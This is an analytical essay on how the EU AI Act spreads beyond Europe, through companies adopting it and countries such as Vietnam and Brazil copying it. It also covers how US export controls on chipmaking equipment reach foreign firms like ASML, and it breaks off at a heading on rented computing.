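In a made-up example, a company earns a yearly profit of €40 million in the EU, before any costs of the AI Act, and €300 million elsewhere. Complying with the Act costs €10 million a year, and a separate EU version costs another €6 million. The company can avoid that €6 million by selling the EU version everywhere, but some customers elsewhere may then buy less because the product is slower, more expensive or less capable. The table gives total profit in millions of euros if those lost sales reduce the company's profit elsewhere by 1 per cent (€3 million) or 4 per cent (€12 million).

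| Choice | 1% loss elsewhere | 4% loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| EU version everywhere | 327 | 318 |
| Separate EU version | 324 | 324 |
| Leave the EU | 300 | 300 |

The company breaks even at a 2 per cent loss, where the loss outside the EU equals the €6 million that a second version costs. Below that, for example at 1 per cent, it does best to sell one global version, so customers in Kampala get a product built to EU rules. At 4 per cent, it splits its product and customers in Kampala get the version that isn't built to those rules.

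In general, a company sells the EU version everywhere if the profit it would lose outside the EU is less than the cost of a separate version. If the loss would be greater, it sells two versions. It leaves the EU if its profit there, before the Act's costs, is less than the cost of compliance plus the smaller of those two amounts. With a 1 per cent loss elsewhere, the company in the example would leave if its EU profit before those costs fell below €13 million.

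The company earns *E* and pays *C* whether it makes one version or two, so neither affects that choice. A large European market therefore keeps companies in Europe, but does not by itself lead them to apply the EU's rules elsewhere. This is easy to miss when arguing directly from the size of the EU's market to its worldwide influence.

A company's size can even make market adoption less likely. If the company earned €3 billion outside the EU, losing 1 per cent of that would cost it €30 million, five times the €6 million cost of a separate version, so it would make the separate version. Siegmann and Anderljung nevertheless thought market adoption particularly likely among large American technology companies with high-risk systems. They could still be right, because a separate version may cost such companies far more than €6 million.

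Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, also written before the Act became law, gives LinkedIn as an example. LinkedIn's algorithms for advertising jobs and finding candidates learn from a single worldwide network of users, so its engineers would struggle to isolate a European part. If buyers elsewhere take EU compliance as a sign of quality and prefer the European version, *L* can also be negative.

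In practice, companies can also decide separately whether to follow each requirement outside the EU. Brookings considers a developer of hiring software, much like the Nairobi company, that already builds different models for different languages and jobs. Such a developer might keep automatic logs everywhere, because logging costs little once its engineers have written the code. But it would have to pay people to provide human oversight in every market, and Brookings expected many companies to skip it outside the EU. An applicant in Kampala might therefore have their application logged but not checked by a person, though the human check would probably help them more.

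A few large companies could lead many small ones to follow EU rules. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* is generally sceptical of the Act's influence, but concedes that if a few technology giants find it cheaper to build once to EU specifications, their suppliers will inherit the requirements. The suppliers' duty would be contractual, so their customers could enforce it but the EU could not.

### The Digital Omnibus

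The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties apply in stages. The high-risk duties for uses such as recruitment were due on 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed them by sixteen months. The law firm Cooley sets out the old and new dates, of which these are the main ones:

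| Duty | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Telling people that they are dealing with a chatbot | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
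| High-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

According to the regulation's preamble, the delay came about because the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities meant to supervise them. This made the burden "heavier than expected". Siegmann and Anderljung had listed the EU's high regulatory capacity as a reason to expect market adoption, partly because well-made rules are easier to follow. The EU has shown less of this capacity than they assumed.

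Until December 2027 the company in the example has no legal reason to spend its €10 million, so it may have no European version to sell abroad. The delay therefore postpones market adoption for about as long as it postpones compliance. It also penalises companies that prepared for August 2026, because they spent the money well before they had to. Their managers may be slower to prepare for the next deadline in case the EU moves that one too. Lewis Silkin (2026), another law firm, warns against waiting, because the underlying duties have not changed and the necessary documentation and risk management take a long time to build. That is sensible advice for a company committed to the European market, but it is not a reason to apply the rules elsewhere.

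The delay could still help later. If the standards are ready in time, compliance should cost less, fewer companies will leave the EU, and a single worldwide version may become easier to design.

A less noticed provision gives companies a reason to maintain separate versions. If a company lawfully puts a high-risk system on the EU market before the new deadline, it can keep selling that system without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. The Nairobi company could start selling its program in Germany in November 2027, then leave the German version unchanged while it improved the East African one. Neither version would have to meet the high-risk requirements. This would work only as long as the older program still sold, which in AI is often not very long.

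### Forecasts and events

Siegmann and Anderljung expected parts of the Act to spread beyond the EU. The Commission's proposal estimated that high-risk systems made up 5 to 15 per cent of the EU's AI market. Among these systems, they thought companies were particularly likely to follow the rules outside the EU for medical devices, some software for managing workers, certain legal technology and some biometric systems. They thought this was less likely for credit scoring and many government uses, where markets tend to be regional. They expected the requirements on risk management, record-keeping, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity to spread most readily.

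None of this can be checked properly yet, because the EU has postponed the duties for worker-management software to December 2027 and those for medical devices to August 2028. A company that applies them worldwide today is doing so before they take effect, based on its own forecast.

The two analysts were more accurate about general-purpose models, which the Commission's original proposal did not classify as high-risk. They noted that legislators might add requirements for such models, and that developers might in any case want products built on their models to meet EU rules by default. Legislators did add requirements, which have applied since August 2025. These models are a good candidate for market adoption because training one is so expensive that few developers would train a second for Europe. However, many of the duties concern documentation and testing, which a developer can carry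 out without changing what users in other countries see. Several American developers have also signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models.

Brookings was most confident about AI in manufactured goods. Making a single version of a product saves money, so foreign manufacturers that export to Europe would probably follow the EU's rules across the whole production line. Brookings added that the EU would not be setting the rules alone, because foreign companies and governments would help write the detailed standards. The Omnibus has since taken machinery out of the direct scope of the Act's high-risk rules. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by August 2028. Manufacturers would have the same reason to follow those requirements outside Europe, but the rules that spread would then come from the machinery law rather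 than the Act.

Brookings predicted that websites everywhere would tell visitors when they were talking to a chatbot, because a short notice is cheaper than a separate European chatbot. In the terms of the example, *L* is close to zero. The EU's disclosure duty has applied only since August 2026, and its effect will be hard to isolate because California passed its own disclosure law for companion chatbots in 2025, so a notice on an American website may have nothing to do with the EU rule. Siegmann and Anderljung saw only a modest chance that such labels would spread, and suggested a different reason why they might, which is that removing them could look dishonest once people are used to them.

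### The Thomson Reuters Foundation study

The most widely reported evidence of the Act's influence comes from a database of almost 3,000 companies, described in Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026). The researchers gave more places to industries where AI poses greater risks to workers, favoured companies with high market values and many employees, and aimed for about 60 per cent from developed markets. They then used a language model to extract only what each company's public documents, such as annual reports and AI policies, explicitly stated. Analysts checked at least a tenth of the sample by hand, and companies could correct or add to their entries.

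Only 13 per cent of the companies said they followed any formal framework for governing AI. Of those, 53 per cent cited the EU AI Act and 12 per cent cited the risk framework of NIST, the American standards agency. The Foundation also found that 47 per cent of the companies citing the Act have their headquarters outside the EU, Hajdari reports in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*.

The absolute numbers behind these percentages are small. Thirteen per cent of the 2,972 companies in the published report (Hajdari gives 2,973) is about 386. About 205 of those, or 7 per cent of the whole sample, cite the Act, and about 96 of the 205 are based outside the EU.

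At least 2,296 of the companies in the sample are based outside the EU, and roughly 4 per cent of these cite the Act, compared with at least 16 per cent of EU companies. Non-EU companies make up nearly half of those citing the Act largely because they make up more than three-quarters of the sample, so their share makes the practice look more common outside the EU than it is.

The companies that cite the Act tend to be those with business in the EU, as Bradford's theory would predict. Hajdari reports that American companies make up 35 per cent of the non-EU group (about 34 companies), and that one in five American IT companies in the database cites the Act. British, Swiss and Norwegian companies, which trade heavily with the EU, are also prominent. The Foundation itself describes the effect as "not yet broad-based".

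Hajdari's article opens by stating that nearly half of the companies citing the Act have no legal obligation to follow it, but the location of their headquarters does not establish that. Under Article 2, an American software company with customers in France must follow the Act for its French business, and many of the 96 companies are probably in that position. To find market adoption, a researcher would have to check whether a company gives customers outside the EU the same protections, which a database of references to the Act cannot show.

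Citing the Act is also not evidence of complying with it. The high-risk duties did not apply to anyone when the researchers collected the data. Companies' descriptions of their own practice also include few of the details that the Act will require. Across the whole sample, 12.4 per cent reported a policy to ensure that a human oversees AI systems. According to Hajdari, even among the companies most engaged with the Act, fewer than one in four assess whether their AI could harm employees' rights.

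Non-EU companies that cite the Act score better than EU companies on basics such as having an AI strategy and board oversight. This may have little to do with the Act, because large companies tend to have more governance of every kind. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO found that 16.4 per cent of the largest companies reported independent resources for AI ethics, against 6 per cent of the smallest. The non-EU companies that cite the Act may be the ones with big legal departments. The study could also miss companies that apply EU rules everywhere but never mention it in an annual report.

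Voluntary pledges have a similar weakness, since they are soft law and a signatory can honour them in Europe alone. data.europa.eu, the EU's open-data portal, reports that more than 230 companies have signed pledges under the AI Pact, a Commission scheme for preparing early for the EU's AI rules. They promise steps such as mapping their AI systems and ensuring human oversight.

### European versions and late launches

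Some companies have treated Europe separately or excluded it. In 2024 Meta released versions of its Llama models that could interpret images, under a licence that gave no rights in them to people or companies based in the EU. It kept the restriction for Llama 4 in 2025. FII Institute's *Politics is local but AI is everywhere*, evidently referring to Meta, attributes the decision to fear of regulatory risk. Companies are especially likely to withhold a free model. Meta charged most users nothing for Llama, so even a modest legal risk could outweigh its small direct profit from European users, and it could exclude them by adding a few lines to the licence.

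Apple also held back its Apple Intelligence features from European iPhones until spring 2025. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law, and Meta was in dispute with European data-protection regulators at the time, so neither case is clear evidence about the AI Act. But both show that large companies can treat Europe differently when they want to, which non-divisibility is supposed to prevent. The Brussels Times, though optimistic about the AI Act's influence, also reports that some American companies responded to earlier EU technology laws by redesigning only their European services.

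A survey by an American trade group suggests that delays are common. ACT | The App Association's *EU-style Tech Regulations Set Back UK and European Startups and SMEs* reports that 58 per cent of developers in the EU and Britain had delayed a launch because of regulation, and more than a third had downgraded features. Sixty per cent of firms said they had faced delays in accessing the most advanced AI models. The group campaigns against such rules in the United States, and the figures include British firms, whose home market the AI Act does not cover.

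Jones (2025), in *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*, reports from the same research that nearly 60 per cent of small European technology companies said regulation had delayed their products, compared with 44 per cent of small American ones. The gap of about 16 points is a fairer estimate of Europe's extra burden than the 60 per cent, but it reflects all the regulations the companies deal with, including data protection and consumer law, not just AI rules.

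## Have other countries copied EU AI rules into their own law?

Some countries have copied parts of the EU's AI rules, but no large economy outside the EU has enacted anything close to the whole AI Act. Vietnam has gone furthest, with an AI law, in force since March 2026, that takes much of its structure and some of its wording from the Act. South Korea and Peru have borrowed less, Brazil's bill is stalled in Congress, Canada's has lapsed, and Japan chose a different kind of law. Copying can bind more companies than market adoption does, because a domestic statute also covers local companies that never sell anything in Europe.

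### Why governments copy

Writing an AI law from scratch takes expertise that many ministries lack, and the AI Act supplies ready-made definitions, lists of risky uses and a procedure for checking products. In *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, Almada (2025) points out that the same countries may also lack the technical and legal expertise to apply the rules on high-risk systems. A ministry can translate the Act's 113 articles fairly quickly, but it then needs people who can judge whether the documentation for a hiring program is adequate.

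Companies may also lobby their governments to copy EU rules. A Brazilian exporter that has already paid to meet those rules gains if its local competitors have to pay too. However, Almada notes that businesses may lobby against EU-style rules if they find them cumbersome or can sell a separate product in Europe. For now there is more reason to expect opposition, because the EU has postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems, so few companies have yet paid for compliance that they would want their rivals to pay for too.

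Some governments hope that adopting AI laws similar to the EU's will improve their access to the European market. Candidates for EU membership have the strongest motive, because they must align their laws with the EU's to join.

### Data protection had a reward for copying

The hope of market access greatly helped the GDPR spread to other countries. According to *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, they were keen to meet its standards so that data could flow freely to and from the EU, and Brazil's data law is one example.

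A country gets this treatment only if the European Commission decides that its data protection is adequate, meaning essentially equivalent to the EU's. Without that decision, each company has to arrange its own safeguards, usually standard contract clauses and an assessment of the destination country's law. The Commission looks at the country's statutes, regulator and courts, and must review its decision at least every four years. South Korea made its data-protection regulator more independent in 2020 and obtained an adequacy decision in 2021.

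The AI Act has no equivalent. If Kenya enacted the Act word for word, the Nairobi company would still have to meet the same requirements for its German sales. The Act's nearest provision allows agreements under which testing bodies in other countries can certify products for the European market. Such an agreement depends on the competence of the testing body, not on whether its country has a similar AI law. It also wouldn't help the Nairobi company, because providers of recruitment software assess their own systems.

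Copying the Act might still save exporters some work, if one set of documents satisfied both regulators. But local firms that don't export would have to comply too, without getting that benefit. Switzerland, which depends heavily on the EU market, has decided not to copy the Act. CEPA reports that the Swiss government wants to stay compatible with the EU but will make targeted changes to existing laws, mainly to implement the Council of Europe's convention.

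### How close are the laws?

The table compares the AI Act with the laws and bills of six countries.

| Jurisdiction | Status | Risk tiers | Banned practices | Duties for general-purpose models | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | In force, applies in stages | Yes | Yes | Yes | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| Vietnam | In force since March 2026 | High, medium, low | Yes, in broad terms | None | Left to the government |
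| South Korea | In force since January 2026 | One "high-impact" class | None | Only above a computing threshold | 30 million won (about €21,000) |
| Peru | Law of 2023, detailed decree of 2025 | Yes | Yes | None | None specific to AI |
| Brazil | Bill, passed by the Senate in 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2% of Brazilian revenue, up to R$50 million |
| Canada | Bill lapsed in January 2025 | One "high-impact" class | No list | In proposed amendments | C$25 million or 5% of worldwide revenue |
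| Japan | In force since 2025 | None | None | None | None |

South Korea's AI Basic Act uses some of the same terms as the EU's rules but is much weaker. CEPA observes that developers of high-impact systems don't need an outside audit or extensive technical documentation before launch. The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reports that officials can fine only companies that ignore an order to correct a breach, and that they will not investigate or punish anyone for at least the first year. The rules on labelling AI-generated content are the closest match to the EU's, though narrower. Only large foreign companies must appoint a local representative. Cho (2026), in *Could you be fined for AI content?*, reports that this applies to companies that meet any one of three thresholds: worldwide revenue of 1 trillion won, Korean revenue of 10 billion won, or a million daily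 users in Korea.

Korea and the EU both set a computing threshold for advanced AI models, so the Korea Herald is only partly right to present Korea's as a departure from the EU's focus on particular uses. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Korea set its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, and in January 2026 its government believed that no existing model met the criteria.

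Brazil's bill is much closer to the Act. It would regulate systems by degree of risk and ban those of "excessive risk", which according to Brasil 247's *Regulamentação da IA deve ser votada na Câmara* include systems that predict crimes from people's personality traits. The Act also bans a version of this. The Brazilian list includes autonomous weapons, whereas the Act does not cover military AI. Developers would have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material they used, much as the Act requires for general-purpose models. The Rio Times' *Brazil’s AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026) notes that they would also have to pay the rights holders, which the Act does not require. The limit on fines comes from Brazil's own data-protection law.

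None of this is law yet. Hugo Motta, the president of the lower house, wanted a vote in June 2026 but postponed it. Lins (2026), in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, reports that the text was unfinished and that Motta wanted an agreement with the Senate first. On 5 November the committee was still waiting for its lead deputy's opinion, and any change to the text would send it back to the Senate. Most of the law would start to apply two years after publication, so probably not before 2029.

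Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, introduced in 2022, would have left the definition of a high-impact system largely to later regulations. The government then proposed amendments that listed high-impact uses, including employment, and added duties for general-purpose systems. The amendments brought the bill closer to the EU's AI Act, but it died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

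Peru passed a short law promoting AI in July 2023, a year before the EU finished its own, so it could have drawn only on the EU's drafts. A decree of September 2025 added prohibited uses and a high-risk category. CEPA counts two Peruvian AI laws that resemble the EU's and seventeen more bills, but reports doubts that the country has the means to enforce them.

Japan's AI Promotion Act of May 2025 mostly directs the government to support AI. Officials may investigate serious harms and advise companies, but they cannot fine them. Almada says that people sometimes describe even the Korean and Japanese laws as products of EU influence, but there is very little to support that in Japan's case.

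Among the candidates for EU membership, Ukraine has published an unusually clear plan. In a 2024 White Paper, its digital ministry proposed starting with voluntary codes and tools to help companies prepare, then passing a law modelled on the AI Act. That law would eventually have to match the Act on every feature in the table. A 2014 treaty, Ukraine's association agreement with the EU, also obliges it to bring many parts of its law closer to the EU's, though the agreement predates the Act.

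### Copying or parallel invention?

Lawmakers who face the same technology will write some of the same rules independently. They could decide to make chatbots identify themselves, for example, without following Europe. To show copying, a researcher can look for shared wording, check whether the timing fits, and find out which laws the drafters said they drew on. The researcher must then rule out a common source for both laws. Shared wording is stronger evidence when it reflects an arbitrary choice, which is why scholars who trace the descent of manuscripts look for shared mistakes.

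Vietnam is a good test case because both a draft and the final law are public. The law firm Baker McKenzie reports that the government ordered a draft in late August 2025 and that the science ministry published one about a month later. The National Assembly passed the law on 10 December. Writing a comprehensive AI law that quickly would be hard without a template, but the speed alone doesn't show that the template was the EU's.

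Vietnam's AI law draws notably on the EU's AI Act, according to *Vietnam's New AI Law Balances Innovation Push With Tight State Control* (Le, 2026). Le also quotes a science ministry official who said the law was safer than South Korea's framework and promoted development "like Japan", which suggests that the drafters had looked at those countries' approaches too.

Vietnam's definition of an AI system is weak evidence that it copied the EU. VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the government's English translation, describes a machine-based system that infers from its inputs to generate "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". The AI Act uses the same words, but the EU took them from the OECD, and Vietnam could have done so too. Only the order of the definition suggests an EU source. Vietnam's law and the AI Act both put autonomy and adaptation first, while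 the OECD mentions them in a separate sentence at the end.

The October 2025 draft, Quốc hội's *Dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025), provides better evidence. It defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models and can spread at scale through the value chain. The AI Act describes the risk in the same unusual way. The draft's definition of a significant change to a system also follows the Act's clause by clause, including the reference to changes that the provider's initial conformity assessment did not foresee. The OECD's definition of an AI system can't explain either similarity.

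Some of this survived into the final law. Both the AI Act and Vietnam's law require labels on deepfakes but relax the rule for works of art. Under the Act, the label on such a work must not "hamper the display or enjoyment of the work". In Vietnam's law, it must not "obstruct the display, performance, or enjoyment of the work". The translator may have consulted the English text of the Act, which would make the wording look more alike than it is, but the exception is the same. Vietnam's law also lists the duties of providers of high-risk systems in nearly the same order as the Act, from risk management through data quality, documentation and logs to human oversight. Another law firm's summary, Rajah & Tann Asia's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026*, concludes that Vietnam took many of its concepts from the Act, and these similarities support that conclusion.

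Yet Vietnam's lawmakers removed several of the draft's most European features before the vote. The draft had four risk levels, including "unacceptable", and VietNamNet reports that the minister still presented four on 21 November. The law passed nineteen days later has three, with a separate list of prohibited acts. Lawmakers also removed the duties for general-purpose models and the definition of systemic risk. MLex's *Vietnam passes first AI law, removes revenue-based penalties* reports that they also removed the provision for fines based on a company's revenue. Industry lobbying or American pressure for lighter rules may have contributed, but there is no direct evidence that either caused these changes.

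Vietnam's government has filled in other parts of its AI rules itself. Dang and Le report in *Vietnam can lead the way in AI regulatory system* that it has listed nearly 50 high-risk systems, in fields including education, banking, and ethnic and religious affairs.

The drafters therefore almost certainly copied from the AI Act, and it is equally clear that the legislature kept only what it wanted. It is much harder to say how much the Act changed Vietnamese policy. Vietnam had already passed some AI provisions in June 2025 and might well have regulated high-risk systems anyway, perhaps in a form closer to Korea's.

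### Three readings of the evidence

CEPA concludes that few countries have imitated the Act because it is too complicated to adopt as is, the EU moved before international talks had settled on an approach, and companies face heavy costs before they can launch anything. Its survey predates Vietnam's law and treats Canada's bill as still alive, so the count should add Vietnam and remove Canada. The conclusion still holds for the larger economies, but counting imitators misses laws that, like Vietnam's, borrow only part of the Act.

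Almada and Radu object to the Act's product-safety approach and worry that countries copying the Act would copy its problems too. The Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. This definition works badly for rights that nobody can quantify, and for many small intrusions that add up to serious harm only over time.

Vietnam's law partly supports Almada and Radu's argument. The legislature left the product-safety requirements for technical files and conformity assessments intact. Baker McKenzie had described the draft as banning real-time biometric identification in public spaces without safeguards, but the enacted list of prohibited acts doesn't mention it. The list does include false content that could seriously harm national security. As Le reports, a Vietnamese court sentenced a Berlin-based journalist to 17 years in prison in December 2025, and the indictment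 cited deepfakes of Communist Party and government leaders. Almada and Radu were concerned with the limits of a faithful copy, but Vietnam's case is worse because its law leaves out protections that the EU has.

Brazil's bill, by contrast, tries to strengthen the fundamental-rights side of the EU's framework, according to Almada. It would, for example, entitle people to an explanation of automated decisions. So a country can copy the form of the Act without weakening rights if its legislature adds its own protections. It is unclear whether Brazil's protections will survive the lower house, and CEPA reports that industry had already got some of the high-risk provisions weakened.

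*Brussels effect or experimentalism?* rejects the picture of one leader and many followers in favour of "experimentalist governance", a theory developed by the political scientists Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin. In this theory, governments share broad aims such as safety and innovation but are unsure how to achieve them, so they try different methods, watch one another's results, and borrow what seems to suit them. The EU would learn from others as much as they learn from it, and its use of the OECD's definition is a small example. The theory also fits the Vietnamese officials who weighed up Korea and Japan well, as it does the lead deputy on Brazil's bill, who, according to TNOnline's *Câmara vai votar a IA, diz Motta*, travelled abroad to study other countries' models.

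The experimentalist account is less convincing on learning from results, because there have been hardly any. Vietnam adopted the EU's system for high-risk AI before the EU had applied it to a single company. The EU then postponed its own deadline, so Vietnam's version will take full effect first. AI systems already running in Vietnam have until March 2027 to comply, or until September 2027 in health care, education and finance. The EU's high-risk duties begin in December 2027. If the experimentalists are right, European officials should be watching Vietnam closely over the next year.

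### What a copied law binds

Like Brazil's data law, Vietnam's AI law binds people in Vietnam and creates no duty to the EU. A company that breaks it answers to the Vietnamese authorities, who can suspend its system. The National Assembly could repeal the law, just as it used this law to repeal AI provisions it had passed six months earlier. The EU's postponement did not change any Vietnamese deadline.

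Ukraine could also repeal an AI law that it had passed as a candidate, though this would somewhat reduce its chances of joining the EU. Once a member, it would lose that freedom, because the AI Act would apply there directly under a treaty that Ukraine had ratified. The Commission could then take Ukraine to the EU's court for failing to enforce the Act.

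## How do US export controls reach companies and states that never agreed to them?

American export controls can govern a sale between a Dutch company and a Chinese one, even if the goods never enter the United States. The EU's AI Act does not go this far, since a foreign company can avoid it by keeping its systems and their output out of Europe. The United States claims authority over many foreign products because they contain American parts, or because their makers used American technology. No treaty gives it this authority over Dutch companies. They obey mainly because they cannot do business without American suppliers, and lately also because the Dutch government has adopted similar controls.

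An export control is a rule that requires a government licence to send listed goods, software or knowledge abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, writes the American rules for AI chips and the machines that make them. Under a 2018 statute, it can change most of these rules without a vote in Congress.

### One Dutch machine, step by step

ASML's NXT:1980i is a lithography machine that prints circuit patterns on silicon wafers using deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. ASML also makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print finer patterns, but has never delivered one to China. Chinese factories can still make advanced chips on DUV machines by exposing each wafer several times, which costs more and yields fewer working chips. Suppose ASML agrees to sell SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, an NXT:1980i for €60 million, of which €9 million pays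 for American components that BIS controls.

The Commerce Control List gives each type of controlled item a code, such as 3B001 for lithography machines and 3A090 for advanced AI chips. Listed items can still be sold abroad, but the exporter may need a licence, depending on the destination, the buyer and the intended use. Officials decide each application, often with a presumption that they will refuse it. If ASML built the NXT:1980i in Texas, it would need a licence to ship it to an advanced chip factory in China.

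US export controls still apply to goods after they leave the United States. If a Dutch company bought an American etching tool and later sold it to a factory in Shanghai, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would treat the sale as a re-export and could require a licence. But ASML assembles its NXT:1980i lithography machine in the Netherlands, so BIS needs another basis for controlling it.

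American components may bring a foreign product under US control. For most goods going to China, this happens if controlled American content makes up more than 25 per cent of the product's value. In the example the share is 15 per cent, so ASML could ship the machine without Washington's permission. Reuters reported in January 2020 that American officials had audited one of ASML's EUV machines, found that it too fell below the threshold, and relied on diplomacy instead. According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), the Dutch government blocked ASML's first EUV sale to China at the last minute in 2019, under heavy American pressure.

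In October 2023 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cut the threshold for controlled US content to zero for lithography machines in the class of ASML's NXT:1980i, if the buyer would use them to make advanced chips and the exporting country did not control their export itself. A single controlled American component was then enough to bring such a machine under US export rules.

The controls also depend on the buyer. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* notes that the technology company Huawei has been on the US Entity List since 2019 and SMIC since 2020. The list names companies, people and institutions whose activities BIS considers contrary to American security or foreign policy. Suppliers need a licence to send listed buyers goods that they could sell freely to others. However, a listing generally affects only goods already under US jurisdiction,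 so SMIC's listing did not stop ASML from selling it an NXT:1980i while the 25 per cent threshold applied.

The Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR) can bring goods under US jurisdiction even if they have no American parts. It applies to some foreign products made with American technology or software, or with equipment that is itself a product of American technology. In 2020 BIS applied an expanded version to Huawei. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that made Huawei's most advanced chips, used American tools on its production lines, and it stopped taking Huawei's orders.

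BIS added two more rules of this kind in December 2024, summarised in Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. One covers chipmaking equipment that contains any American chips. BIS counts chips made with American machines as American, so *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, from the think tank CSIS, concludes that effectively every chip on earth qualifies. By that definition, the rule would cover nearly every modern lithography machine. But BIS exempted equipment shipped from 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, and it could withdraw the exemption without asking them.

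In September 2024, the Netherlands began requiring export licenses for ASML's NXT:1980i machine. The zero threshold in the October 2023 US rule applied only if the exporting country had no control of its own, so ASML could then apply to the Dutch government instead of the US government. In effect, the rule had let the Dutch government choose between controlling the machine itself and leaving the decision to the United States.

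American law can also restrict the people involved in a sale. Since October 2022, US citizens and companies have needed a licence to support advanced chip production in China, even if the work involves no American goods. ASML responded by telling its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers. BIS later relaxed this rule for Americans who work for companies from close allies.

### What a seller risks by refusing

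If ASML had shipped the machine in early 2024 without the American licence it then needed, BIS could have imposed a civil penalty of up to twice the value of the sale, or €120 million in this example. Wilful violations are also crimes, punishable by up to 20 years in prison. ASML has subsidiaries and other assets in the United States from which BIS could collect a fine.

ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* lists fines, seizure of assets and loss of access to American technology as possible penalties. Loss of access would probably hurt ASML most, because its San Diego subsidiary, Cymer, makes light sources for its machines.

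The Chinese telecoms company ZTE shows how quickly this penalty can work. ZTE had broken US rules that China never agreed to by selling equipment with American parts to Iran, and had then misled the investigators. In April 2018 BIS barred American companies from supplying it, and within a month ZTE had stopped its main operations. To have the ban lifted, it paid $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow, replaced its board and accepted compliance monitors chosen by the US government.

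In the ASML example, too, American law would place the duty on the company. The Netherlands would not have broken any promise to the United States by letting the machine leave.

### The Wassenaar Arrangement

Governments can agree on export controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, which succeeded a Western Cold War body in 1996. Its 42 participating states include the United States, the Netherlands, Japan and Russia, but not China. They agree on a list of weapons and dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses), and each state then decides under its own law which exports to allow. The arrangement is soft law, so a government that ignored the list would not breach a treaty.

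But national law can give the list legal force. The EU copies it into a regulation that binds exporters throughout the Union. EUV machines were on the list, so ASML already needed a Dutch licence for the 2019 sale, and the government could stop the sale by withholding the licence. The NXT:1980i was not on the list.

The United States could have tried to add its chip controls to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a multilateral export control agreement. But CSIS explains that additions require every member's consent, can usually be made only once a year, and can take three years even when the process goes well. Russia is a member, so it can block any proposal. The founding document also rules out controls directed against a particular state or group of states, whereas the American chip controls explicitly target China and a few other countries. Some like-minded members have therefore started to coordinate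 informally without Russia, an approach known as "Wassenaar minus one".

Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, the Netherlands has the same power to refuse export controls as the United States. The foreign direct product rule (FDPR) suits the US government better because the Netherlands has no vote on it.

### How the Netherlands and Japan adopted their own controls

The United States announced its first broad controls on chips and chipmaking equipment for China in October 2022. American officials knew the controls would not work for long if Chinese factories could buy similar equipment from the Dutch company ASML or Japan's Tokyo Electron. In January 2023 the American, Dutch and Japanese governments reportedly reached an agreement, but they never published a text, and nothing suggests that they meant it as a treaty.

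The Netherlands and Japan then acted under laws they already had. In June 2023 the Netherlands issued a regulation requiring licences for previously uncontrolled chipmaking equipment. It relied on Article 9 of the EU's export control regulation, which lets a member state add its own controls for reasons of public security. Japan added controls on 23 types of equipment under a 1949 foreign trade law. Neither measure named China, but this did not placate the Chinese government, whose ambassador in The Hague had warned that Dutch cooperation with Washington would have consequences.

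The Dutch and Japanese controls are domestic laws that follow another country's policy, much like Vietnam's AI law, although the Netherlands faced far more direct pressure than Vietnam did. Either the Netherlands or Japan could repeal its controls without breaching a known treaty with the United States. The United States also apparently tried to match the Dutch and Japanese rules when BIS tightened its own equipment controls in October 2023, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023).

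CSIS compared the legal powers of the main suppliers, with these results:

| Power | United States | Allies | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control goods that are not on a multilateral list | Yes | Generally yes | Yes |
| List particular foreign companies | Yes | None in the EU, limited in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | Yes |
| Control goods by use, beyond weapons and military uses | Yes | No, with the possible exception of the EU | Yes |
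| Control foreign-made goods abroad | Yes | No meaningful equivalent | Yes |

The first row matters most for a lithography machine. The Netherlands could stop the sale to SMIC without an Entity List or a foreign direct product rule (FDPR) because ASML assembles the machine on Dutch territory. CSIS therefore attributes the remaining gaps partly to allies' limited willingness to act and limited capacity for enforcement, as well as to missing legal powers.

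The largest gap in the controls is maintenance. ChinaTalk reports that ASML and Tokyo Electron are still allowed to service machines in Chinese factories known to make advanced chips, including models they can no longer sell there, while American toolmakers are not. Lithography machines need constant adjustment and new parts, so this servicing is very valuable to the factories. The gap also annoys the American companies, which gave up this income expecting that their foreign rivals would soon have to do the same.

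### From chips to rented computing

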